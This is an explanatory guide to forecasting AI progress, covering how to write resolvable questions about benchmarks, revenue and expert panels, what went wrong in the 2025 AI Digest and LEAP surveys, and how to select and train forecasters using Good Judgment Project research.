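*Will more than half of a named panel agree, on December 31, 2027, that a commercially available AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile software engineer of 2025 on at least 90% of the job's tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor?*

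This question covers the whole job and includes the price. It leaves out whether any company has handed the job over to AI, and the remaining 10% of tasks might be the ones that require an engineer. The answer also depends on who sits on the panel.

Some more direct versions of a question have no possible source for an answer. Planned Obsolescence defines parity as the point at which the leading AI company would be better off firing its whole human technical staff than giving up its AI agents. The definition is clear, but no company is likely to run the experiment.

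### Which kind of milestone to use

| Milestone | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Quick and cheap to check | Has a ceiling, and may contain errors |
| Task time horizon | Stays meaningful as models improve | Needs many long tasks, and depends on statistical choices |
| Company revenue | Has no ceiling and shows what customers pay for | Says little about which abilities improved |
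| Developer's own risk rating | Concerns dangerous abilities directly | The developer can change the scale |
| Adoption | Shows effects outside AI companies | Depends on how a survey defines and counts use |
| Panel's later verdict | Can cover things nobody measures | Mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel |

The easiest measures to check are often further from what people want to know. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) compares three indicators for forecasting when AI will automate coding: task time horizon, revenue, and uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers). It gives uplift the most weight, partly because the level that would correspond to automated coding is clearer for uplift than for the other two. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue.

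Adoption questions usually depend on someone repeating a survey. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market that copies a LEAP question, relies on a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If there is none, a panel appointed by the Forecasting Research Institute can choose a similar study. The question can then still be scored, but the substitute study could define "assisted" differently and get a very different number.

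Picking only milestones that are easy to score also gives a biased view of AI progress. Planned Obsolescence notes that easily specified tasks are disproportionately easy for AI systems. If ten such milestones arrive early, forecasters should therefore be careful about concluding that vaguer ones, such as planning a wedding, will be early too.

### What went wrong in the 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents and unusually detailed resolution rules, but several of its questions still caused trouble.

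Four of the questions concerned the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models, from Low to Critical. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework behind these ratings and removed persuasion as a category, so the question about persuasion never got an answer. The questions about cybersecurity and model autonomy had already resolved "yes" under the old framework. The fourth category, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, remained in altered form. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare that question ambiguous, but it eventually resolved "yes". With a fallback rule written in advance, forecasters could have known whether the nearest new category would count.

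The revenue question was about the combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total for OpenAI and Anthropic alone at around $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. A forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have answered about $14 billion using the survey's figure and about $19 billion using Epoch AI's.

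Annualized revenue is also easy to confuse with a full year's revenue, and the two differ greatly in a fast-growing company. If annualized revenue grows at a steady percentage rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the question's resolved value, the companies take in about $15 billion over the year. Epoch AI doubts that this confusion explains much of the error in the forecasts. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used annualized revenue, two clearly used full-year revenue, and 22 were too vague to tell. A worked example beside the answer box would have made clear which figure to forecast.

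xAI then bought the social network X, whose advertising revenue has little to do with AI models. The organizers decided to estimate xAI's AI-related revenue instead, which turned a question about reported figures into one that partly depends on their own judgment.

Some forecasts for RE-Bench were above the test's apparent maximum score. A score of 1 on each task matches a human expert's reference solution, and Epoch AI calculates an average maximum of 1.82 from the task ceilings in the survey's background material. Those ceilings were estimates of what a person could do in a week, and the same material gave a limit of around 2 without a deadline, so a forecast of 1.9 was not necessarily a mistake. But the explanations suggest that the people who forecast above 1.82 had not considered a ceiling at all. An online form can catch this by showing the limit and asking forecasters to confirm any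 answer above it.

Several questions depended on which results AI developers and testers chose to publish. The RE-Bench question specified all seven of the benchmark's tasks, but it resolved using a score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five. Nobody had published scores for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better. On Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, many respondents lowered their forecasts because they expected companies not to disclose that their models had strong hacking skills.

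The starting figure and the final result can also come from different testers. For FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the survey listed a score of about 24% for o3, based on OpenAI's own tests. The question resolved on tests by Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was closer to 18.7%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, such gaps may arise because OpenAI used better supporting software or more computing power, or tested on a different subset of problems.

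The organizers' 2026 survey names Eli Lifland, who helped run the 2025 edition, as the final judge. He was in charge of resolution decisions in 2025 while also entering forecasts himself, and AI Futures Project reports that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. His anonymity removed the temptation to win publicly, but a judge who makes no forecasts would be better.

### Letting a panel decide

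No benchmark or company figure would satisfy everyone as a test for AGI. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members for the probability that, before 2100, more than 50% of panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year they would expect this. The definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and has the same thresholds for performance and cost as the software engineer example above. The question can resolve without agreement on a single test, but someone has to keep a suitable panel together for as long as the question stays open.

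Forecasters must also predict how the panel will vote, which is not quite the same as predicting AI progress. LEAP's first report confused the two. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario for AI progress, but the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The commentator Yarrow Bouchard noticed the error, and titotal worked out its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

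Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of panelists to recognize it, and if it doesn't, 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of votes is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

This is the best answer under squared-error scoring, which LEAP used. Under absolute-error scoring, the best answer would be the median outcome, which is 20% because a 20% vote is much more likely than a 90% one. Neither answer is the 23% that readers wanted to know. An answer of 50% is just as hard to interpret, since it could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance or from someone who thinks the panel votes at random.

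It is also unclear which question people answered. The full text ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted to misreading it. The institute corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as a predicted share of panelists. It defended the format, arguing that a direct question about "rapid" progress can't be scored if people still disagree in 2030, that a panel's verdict is more trustworthy than one person's, and that the error barely affects the report's main findings. titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands, but suggests asking experts for their own probability of each scenario, to show what they believe, as well as a prediction about the panel, which organizers can score.

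The later AGI question, "Will more than 50% agree?", avoids part of the problem because it has a yes-or-no answer, which makes a probability the right kind of response. That probability still combines forecasters' views about AI with their views about the panel.

Bouchard raised a separate objection to the scenarios in a comment on titotal's post. Even the slowest scenario had household robots that could load and unload a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Someone who expected less progress than that had no accurate option and had to pick the nearest one.

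### When the benchmark changes before the deadline

A benchmark can stop being useful, or turn into a different test, while a question about it is still open. Both happened in 2026 to FrontierMath Tier 4, which began as 50 research-level mathematics problems. In January, the AI Digest survey asked what the best score would be by December 31, and Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* reproduces the survey's rules. The rules count any updated version "with comparable difficulty" that Epoch AI releases. They also exclude systems that cost more than paying a person to do the same work, and allow the judge to adjust scores if a model was trained on the problems.

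On May 11, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version came out on June 12. It fixed 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Before the revision, a trader on Manifold noted that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% and that all models together had solved 20 of the 48 private problems. On the new version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved problem and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

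In May, Manifold's traders gave only a 4% chance to a final score of 90% or more. They were wrong partly because the models improved very quickly, and probably also because of the test itself. If all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to answer correctly, no system could have scored above 62% on the original 50. A forecaster who correctly predicted AI progress could therefore still have misjudged the final score by not expecting Epoch AI to repair its benchmark.

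The judge still has to decide whether the new version is of comparable difficulty. Correcting mistakes arguably leaves the intended difficulty unchanged, but it makes high scores much easier to reach. The same decision matters for a Metaculus question about the highest Tier 4 score before September 2026. The community forecast was 35.2%, which is close to GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the old version and more than 50 points below Claude Fable 5's score on the new one.

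METR's measure has changed too. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the 50% task time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A forecast close to a threshold could therefore be scored as right or wrong depending on when someone checks the page.

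In the AI Digest survey, forecasters predict the doubling time instead of the longest time horizon, which reduces the effect of any single measurement. According to a trader on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the organizers fit a line to the logarithms of all record-setting results in the 12 months up to the latest record. The question can still be resolved if METR publishes nothing more, but the answer then describes an earlier period. If METR had stopped publishing after Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the question about 2026 would have resolved at 3.7 months, based almost entirely on data from 2025.

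Question writers can't always count on having a harder benchmark to replace a saturated one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. Models might also master the new tasks before the set is finished.

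One alternative is an index that combines many benchmarks and has no fixed maximum, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, though its publisher can still rescale it. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores, but if their meaning has changed, it lets the judge convert them to the old scale or declare the question ambiguous. Another alternative is to ask when a model will first reach 90% on a named version of a benchmark. Saturation then resolves the question, provided someone keeps testing new models on that version.

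## How good forecasters are found

An organizer can identify good forecasters by their past results, working habits, test scores, or how their forecasts compare with a crowd's. Past results take longest to collect and predict future accuracy best. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, compared many such measures on 515 Good Judgment Project volunteers who worked alone. They split each volunteer's questions at random into two halves and checked how well a measure from one half predicted accuracy in the other. Test scores, education and similar details came from surveys.

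In the table, a higher correlation means that a measure is more closely linked to accuracy. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in accuracy that the measure explains.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 | 55% |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecasts | 0.60 | 36% |
| Small updates | 0.45 | 20% |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 | 10% |
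| Intelligence tests | 0.27 | 7% |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 | 1% |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0.10 | 1% |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 | 0% |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 0% |

These figures come from geopolitical questions, and people who do well on those may not do equally well on AI.

### Past results

Atanasov and Himmelstein still recommend the Good Judgment Project's approach to anyone with the resources. An organizer would start with thousands of forecasters, ask them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the best 2%.

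Fifteen answers per person can separate a strong group of forecasters from a weak one, although ranking individuals reliably takes 100 or more. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 of the project's forecasters over two years and 199 questions. After the first 25 questions had closed, of which people had answered about 15 on average, the researchers picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. The two groups' scores stayed about half a standard deviation apart on the remaining questions.

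Forecasting skill looks less stable from one year to the next. The correlation of 0.74 comes from comparing two random halves of the same set of questions, answered over the same period. The correlations between people's ranks in consecutive seasons were only 0.37 and 0.44, perhaps because people's effort and circumstances change. They were 0.25 and 0.18 for traders in the project's prediction markets, who were ranked by earnings. An organizer should therefore trust a recent record more than an old one, and a record from a poll more than one from a market.

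An imperfect correlation also means regression to the mean. People with outstanding results in one season will usually be closer to average in the next, because luck helped many of them. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% are on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. With a correlation of 0.4 between seasons, they should average about one standard deviation better than the mean the following year, which is still good enough to beat five people out of six.

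The original superforecasters did better than this. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, with some regression to the mean. *Book Review* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, takes the same 70% from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, along with a year-to-year correlation of 0.65. That correlation alone can't account for the 70%, because on a bell curve only about a quarter of one year's top 2% would be in the top 2% again the next year. The rest probably came from the elite teams that superforecasters joined once promoted, or from an easier standard for keeping the title than for earning it. An organizer who hires people for their records and then leaves them to work alone should expect a bigger drop.

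Good records mostly reflect discrimination rather than calibration. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, discrimination on half of the questions correlated at 0.57 with overall accuracy on the other half, while calibration correlated at 0.36. Most of the volunteers were already fairly well calibrated, so checking calibration alone would not find the best of them.

The main drawback of selecting forecasters on past results is the wait for those results. A new AI project can't spend nine months on qualifying rounds if its first forecasts are due this quarter, and the events that matter most to it may be years away.

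### Working habits

Forecasters' habits can be observed within weeks, before any question has resolved, and the most informative ones are in how they revise their forecasts. Accurate forecasters tend to revise often and in small steps, for example from 30% to 35% and then to 38%, while others jump from 30% to 60% and back. Most of the project's forecasters moved their probabilities more than an ideal reasoner would have from the same starting point, and those with the most excess movement tended to be less accurate.

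Frequent updates and small updates seem to reflect different things. Frequent updating helps partly because it keeps a forecast current, since the tournament scored every day a question was open. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast, the effect of updating disappeared. An organizer who plans to survey a panel only once should therefore give frequent updating little weight. People who make small updates also tend to be close to the crowd (a correlation of 0.66), probably because people who start near a sensible forecast need to change it less.

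The time people spend on a question also helps identify good forecasters. In the second year, those who spent longer before forecasting tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.30. Among the 515 volunteers, however, those who attempted more questions tended to be slightly less accurate.

In Mellers and colleagues' data, updating and time spent together explained 29% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 10% for tests of intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Adding training and teamwork to all of these raised the total to 41%. The researchers fitted and tested these models on the same data, so the figures would be lower for new forecasters.

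Many platforms also ask forecasters to explain their reasoning. In the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, forecasters tended to be more accurate if they mentioned groups of similar past cases, called comparison classes (correlations of 0.18 to 0.32), weighed opposing considerations (0.20 to 0.28) or, to a lesser extent, wrote more (0.12 to 0.22). Those who wrote about the past also tended to be more accurate, while those who wrote a lot about the future tended to be less accurate.

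Some of these signs may not transfer to other subjects. Expressions of uncertainty were associated with higher accuracy on the public site Good Judgment Open but with lower accuracy in statements forecasting company earnings.

The bigger weakness of selecting on habits is that candidates can change them once they know what the organizer wants. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?* points out that frequent updaters may do well, but this doesn't mean that paying people to update would make them accurate. The commenter compares this to online games, where paying players to spend money would spoil any link between spending and success. Written reasons have the same problem, since a language model can now produce a long, balanced explanation for any forecast. Organizers learn more from habits if they record them without announcing them as criteria.

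### Comparing forecasters with the crowd

Intersubjective scores also don't require outcomes. The simplest, a proxy score, replaces the outcome in the Brier score with the crowd's combined forecast. If a forecaster says 30% and the crowd says 20%, the proxy score is (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01. Lower scores are better.

Scoring forecasters by how closely they agree with the crowd often works because a crowd's average is usually more accurate than most of its members, while a single outcome depends a lot on luck. Suppose the true probability of an event is 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 50%. The event happens three times in ten, and each time it does, the worse forecaster gets the better Brier score. If the crowd is also at 30%, the better forecaster gets the better proxy score every time.

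Using simulations and a study of 894 people, *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* shows that intersubjective measures captured forecasting ability more efficiently than scores based on outcomes.

In the Good Judgment Project's data, closeness to the crowd predicted accuracy less well than past accuracy did. But it was the best measure that didn't require any outcomes, and its correlation with accuracy was still 0.52 when Atanasov and Himmelstein used only each person's first forecast on a question. In another analysis they review, which compared forecasters in pairs after 30 questions, the forecaster with the better proxy score was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

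When Atanasov and Himmelstein combined the measures that need no outcomes, the best predictor of accuracy was how close a forecaster's first forecasts were to the crowd's, followed by how close they were to 0% or 100%. The best forecasters tended to lean the same way as the crowd, but more confidently. Atanasov and Himmelstein caution that this pattern might disappear if the organizers moved the crowd's combined forecasts further from 50% before making the comparison.

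#### Asking people to predict the crowd

Proxy scores create bad incentives. If an organizer announces that candidates will be selected by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's, candidates will report what they expect others to say. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project had no reason to imitate each other because their feedback was based on real outcomes.

Organizers can avoid this by asking forecasters two questions: "What is your probability?" and "What do you think the group's median will be?" Organizers score the second answer, called a metaprediction, by its distance from the group's actual median. If they score the first answer on the outcome, forecasters do best by answering both questions honestly.

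Skill at predicting other people's forecasts, called metaprediction, can also help identify good forecasters. Helmer (2024) found that it was strongly linked to forecasting accuracy. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, small groups with good intersubjective scores, and even single forecasters, came close to the accuracy of much larger crowds. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend such measures for topics where outcomes arrive too slowly to provide feedback.

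#### When the crowd is wrong

Suppose the true probability that a new model passes some threshold is 70%, but the crowd says 30%. A forecaster who says 70% gets a proxy score of 0.16, and one who repeats the crowd's 30% gets a perfect 0. Over many such questions, the first would average a Brier score of 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale and the second 0.37, so the proxy score ranks the worse forecaster higher.

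Occasional mistakes by the crowd do little harm. If it is too high on some questions and too low on others, the errors add about the same amount to everyone's average proxy score and leave the ranking intact. The damage comes from errors that always point the same way. If the true probability is q and the crowd is always off by b, a forecaster who says f gets

proxy score = (f − q − b)².

This score is lowest for someone who shares the crowd's bias of b. More questions don't help, because they only make the score better at identifying such people.

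Judging forecasters by their closeness to the crowd can mislead on AI questions, because AI forecasters have tended to err in the same direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. In the institute's April 2026 survey, someone who expected the longest 80% task time horizon to reach ten hours by December would have scored poorly on this measure, because the forecast was about three times the experts' median. That May, METR reported a horizon of just over three hours, already close to that median, which made the ten-hour forecast look much more reasonable.

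Atanasov and Himmelstein accept this limit. They see intersubjective scores mainly as a way to find a small group that is about as accurate as a large crowd, and as a less reliable way to find accurate people with unusual views. They also describe the contribution score, which is better suited to the second purpose. It measures how much the crowd's accuracy falls when the organizer leaves one person out. If 19 equally skilled people make the same forecast and a twentieth makes a very different one, the twentieth may be the only one adding information. But the organizer can calculate this score only after the questions resolve.

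Metapredictions, or forecasts of what other forecasters will say, offer partial protection in the meantime. If a forecaster says 70% and correctly predicts that the group will say 30%, they know what others think and disagree anyway, whereas a forecaster who expected everyone else to say 70% too may have missed something. A good metaprediction makes simple ignorance a less likely explanation for the disagreement, though it doesn't show that the dissenter is right.

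### Tests

A test can rank candidates within an hour of their applying. Researchers have tried three main types: problems with correct answers, questionnaires about how people think, and quizzes about the subject.

The tests that best identify good forecasters use problems with correct answers, such as number puzzles, visual patterns and the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, two free tests, of numeracy and cognitive reflection, predicted accuracy as well as a longer set that included paid tests did. Such tests are most useful early on. Mellers and colleagues found that scores on a visual pattern test correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions of the tournament and only 0.10 on the last 50, possibly because practice narrowed the gap between high and low scorers.

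Questionnaires have been poor at identifying good forecasters. The Good Judgment Project found no significant relation between people's accuracy and how far they described themselves as "foxes", who draw on many small ideas, rather than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big one. Tetlock's earlier study of experts had suggested that foxes forecast better, and many popular accounts repeat this. Active open-mindedness, the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view, predicted accuracy only weakly. People who rated themselves as more conscientious were slightly less accurate. Applicants can also claim to have a trait once it is known to be desirable.

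#### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

The strongest results for tests come from the Forecasting Research Institute. The latest version of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the institute's one-hour test, which combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions, explains 75% of the variation in people's forecasting accuracy. Accounts of an earlier draft put the figure at a little over 60% for the whole test and around 40% for the cognitive tasks alone.

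In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues analyzed the cognitive tasks separately, using data from the same project. In the first study, 170 people recruited through Facebook took tests that gave 20 scores and made forecasts on 15 questions. The test results correlated at 0.71 with forecasting accuracy and explained about 50% of its variation. In the second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was 0.67 and the test results explained about 45% of the variation.

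One surprisingly good predictor of forecasting accuracy is a task that measures denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer a 9-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance because nine is bigger than one. The task takes two or three minutes, and its scores alone correlated with accuracy at above 0.5. Another task asks people to revise a probability as new evidence arrives. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that this kind of reasoning and sensitivity to base rates predict accuracy even after accounting for general intelligence.

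These figures are much higher than the 7% to 10% from the Good Judgment Project, probably partly because the Facebook recruits were more varied. The project's volunteers all had degrees, and on average they scored about the same as MIT students on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Since nearly all of them did well on the test, it couldn't explain much of the difference between them.

The newer studies also used different forecasting questions. Everyone answered the same set, and each question was about the future value of a number that people could track over time. The project divided each forecast's error by the number's past variability, so that fuel prices and percentages could be scored on the same scale (Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*). Extending a series of numbers is more like solving a puzzle than predicting whether a leader will resign is. Some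 AI questions are of this kind, such as what a benchmark score will be next December, but others are not, such as which company will release a model first.

#### Shorter and adaptive tests

The full set of cognitive tests takes about 103 minutes. Merkle and colleagues looked for a shorter one by estimating how much each test reveals about people at different levels of ability. In a simplified form, their model predicts a person's score on a test, as a fraction of the maximum, as

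expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β + αθ)),

where θ is the person's ability in standard deviations from the average, β is how easy the test is, and α is how strongly scores depend on ability. A test reveals most about people at the levels where its expected score changes fastest compared with random variation.

Selecting tests by how much of this information they provide per minute gave a 17-minute set whose average score had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.67 for a 38-minute set and 0.70 for all the tests.

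Merkle and colleagues also built an adaptive version. It starts with the test that is most informative about an average person, estimates the candidate's ability, then picks the remaining test that is most informative about someone at that level, and repeats. In a simulation with 146 people from the first study, the correlation between estimated ability and forecasting accuracy stopped rising after about an hour of testing. The procedure chose similar tests in a similar order for nearly everyone, so a small project would lose little by giving all candidates the same short set.

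#### Better at finding weak forecasters

The Forecasting Proficiency Test is better at identifying poor forecasters than elite ones, according to an account of an early draft. Merkle and colleagues' results support this for the cognitive tasks, which generally gave more information about people of below-average ability.

The formula above shows how this can happen. On an easy test with β = 2 and α = 1, the expected score is 73% for someone one standard deviation below average, 88% for an average person and 95% for someone one standard deviation above. The test separates weak from average candidates by 15 points, but average from strong ones by only 7.

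Setti and colleagues found that harder questions measure skilled forecasters better, so an organizer could add some for applicants who do well on the initial questions.

The latest results for the whole test are more encouraging. The top 20% of test takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. But only two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. In a pool of 1,000 people that included 20 potential superforecasters, choosing the top quarter would select 250 people, including about 13 of the 20. The test is a good first filter, but the organizer would still need another way to find those 13.

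### Choosing an AI panel in two months

Suppose an organizer has 300 applicants, wants a panel of 40, and must begin forecasting AI milestones in nine weeks. Nine weeks is too short to build a proper track record, so the plan below uses fast measures to remove weak candidates and slower ones to choose among the rest. The numbers of people and questions are illustrative.

| Weeks | What happens | Who remains |
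|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check existing records and give everyone else a short test | About 225 |
| 2–4 | Trial with 45 short questions | Those who finish |
| 5–7 | Questions resolve | No change |
| 8 | Score the trial and choose the panel | 40 |

In the first week, candidates take a test of about 15 minutes, with tasks on numeracy, cognitive reflection, denominator neglect and number series. Anyone with a recent record of 100 or more scored questions can skip it, since the record is better evidence of forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *fpt-battery* provides reusable versions of the project's cognitive tasks. Employers should get legal advice before testing their own staff, because employment rules may restrict tests that resemble IQ tests.

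The organizer should reject only the bottom quarter of applicants by test score. People who volunteer to forecast AI will probably resemble the Good Judgment Project's educated volunteers more than a varied Facebook sample, so a correlation of about 0.3 between test scores and accuracy is a reasonable guess. If scores and accuracy both follow bell curves, rejecting the bottom quarter keeps about 89% of the most accurate tenth of applicants, while rejecting the bottom half keeps only 71%. A harsher cut makes sense for a more varied pool, where the correlation may be higher. With a correlation of 0.6, rejecting the bottom half would keep about 90% of the most accurate tenth.

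Candidates in the trial then answer 15 questions a week for three weeks, and all the questions resolve by the end of week 7. Thirty are about ordinary numbers, such as exchange rates, fuel prices and polling averages, and 15 are about AI, such as which company will lead a public ranking on a given day. For every question, candidates give their own forecast, a guess at the group's median and a sentence or two of reasons. They can't see anyone else's answers, so they can't copy them. They also return once to revise their forecasts, which shows who is willing to keep up the work.

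Thirty of the 40 places go to the candidates with the best combined score on the ordinary questions, which weights accuracy and closeness to the group equally. Atanasov and Himmelstein's model also weighted the two about equally when they had both kinds of data. The organizer leaves the AI questions out of this ranking because rewarding closeness to the group could penalize people who correctly expect faster progress, and because a single model release could decide most of the 15 outcomes.

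The other ten places go to people whose AI forecasts were far from the group's. To qualify, they must have predicted the group's median accurately and given specific evidence for disagreeing, such as a recent result that others had overlooked. Some of them will be wrong, but a panel chosen entirely for agreement would have no one to point out a shared mistake.

Domain experts go through the same process as everyone else. A short quiz about AI, in which people also rate their confidence in each answer, is a better use of time than a review of their publications. In the Good Judgment Project, knowledge of politics slightly predicted accuracy, but self-rated expertise did not. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that little evidence comes from outside geopolitics and economics, so the organizer should record the quiz results and check later whether they predicted accuracy.

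Six months after the panel starts, the organizer should have enough resolved AI questions to identify and replace the members who have done worst. The scores of members who stood out in the trial will probably have moved closer to the average by then, so one mediocre half-year is not a good reason to drop someone.

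## What training does to accuracy

After choosing a panel, an organizer can try to improve it with a short course. The best evidence that this works comes from the Good Judgment Project, which gave randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training in each of its four yearly tournaments. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained volunteers had Brier scores 6 to 12% better than untrained ones, depending on the year (the abstract gives 6 to 11%). A later analysis of the same tournaments suggests that the benefit may disappear under a different scoring rule. There is no published controlled trial of whether training improves forecasts on AI questions.

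### The Good Judgment Project's experiment

The project randomly assigned volunteers to take a training course or no course. Each year they could choose among 100 to 150 questions that US intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Returning volunteers generally stayed in the same group, except for the top 2% of each group, who became superforecasters and left the comparison.

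In the first year, the project tried two courses. One, on probabilistic reasoning, taught forecasters to find similar past cases, average several estimates, use statistical models, treat historical trends with caution, and watch for common biases. The other, scenario training, closely resembled courses that intelligence analysts already took. It taught forecasters to check that their probabilities added up to 100%, question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and consider the best and worst cases before settling on a range.

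The two courses worked about equally well, improving Brier scores by 10% and 11%, so part of the gain may have come from being encouraged to think harder about forecasts rather than from the specific lessons. The experiment can't separate these effects because the control group took no course. Extra effort doesn't seem to explain the gains in Year 4, though, when trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and writing explanations, compared with 4.1 in the control group.

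The project merged the two courses in Year 2. From Year 3 it taught ten principles under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, with short quizzes throughout.

| Letter | Principle | What forecasters should do |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes | Find similar past cases and see how often the event happened |
| H | Hunt for the right information | Look for evidence that bears on the question |
| A | Adjust and update | Change the forecast when the evidence warrants it |
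| M | Mathematical and statistical models | Use a model where a suitable one exists |
| P | Post-mortem analysis | Review past forecasts to learn from them |
| S | Select | Pick the right questions (Year 3), or decide how much effort each deserves (Year 4) |
| K | Know the power players | Work out what the people in charge want |
| N | Norms and protocols | Consider how institutions usually behave |
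| O | Other perspectives | Take other political viewpoints into account |
| W | Wildcards | Allow for accidents and surprises |

In Year 4, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. They cited comparison classes in only 580 explanations, but those forecasts were the most accurate. The four KNOW principles are about politics. Three had no clear link with accuracy, and the fourth, considering other perspectives, was associated with worse forecasts. Post-mortems were also associated with worse forecasts, probably because people write them after a mistake. This is weak evidence about which lessons work, since the forecasters chose the boxes themselves and better forecasters may have thought of comparison classes more often. Chang and colleagues designed the course to win a tournament and never tested its parts separately.

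### How large the gains were

The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, with the number of people in brackets. The scores are rounded, so the percentages don't match them exactly.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probabilistic reasoning | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 1, scenarios | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
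| 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The gains were statistically significant every year, including after Chang and colleagues standardized the scores within each question to allow for people choosing easier or harder ones. In standardized terms, the gap between the groups was 0.6 of the typical difference between individual forecasters in Year 2 and about 0.3 in Years 3 and 4. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen trained forecaster would have beaten a randomly chosen untrained one about 66% of the time in Year 2 and 58% in Year 4. (It would be 50% if training did nothing.)

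These effects are modest, but the training is very cheap. On the 0-to-1 scale they are between 0.01 and 0.025, too small to notice in one person without a few hundred questions. Choosing the right people matters more. In the second year, superforecasters beat ordinary teams by 0.14 on the 0-to-2 scale, while training improved scores by 0.05, although the superforecasters' lead also reflects the elite teams they worked in.

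### Practice and ability

Trained and untrained volunteers made about the same number of forecasts in total, but the trained ones returned to the same question more often. In Year 3 they made 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 in the control group. Chang and colleagues' estimates suggest that this extra updating explains only a small part of training's benefit. In Years 1 and 3, the standardized accuracy gaps between the groups were 0.12 and 0.09, and updating accounted for 0.02 of each, or roughly a fifth. In Years 2 and 4 they found no significant contribution.

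A year of practice without a training course did not measurably improve accuracy. In Year 2, untrained veterans averaged a Brier score of 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers, and in Year 3 they did slightly worse than newcomers. The veterans could see their scores and rankings throughout the previous tournament. The project had promoted the top 2% of performers out of the group, but removing them changes the average too little to hide a real improvement. An organizer shouldn't expect a panel to get better just by answering questions and looking at a leaderboard.

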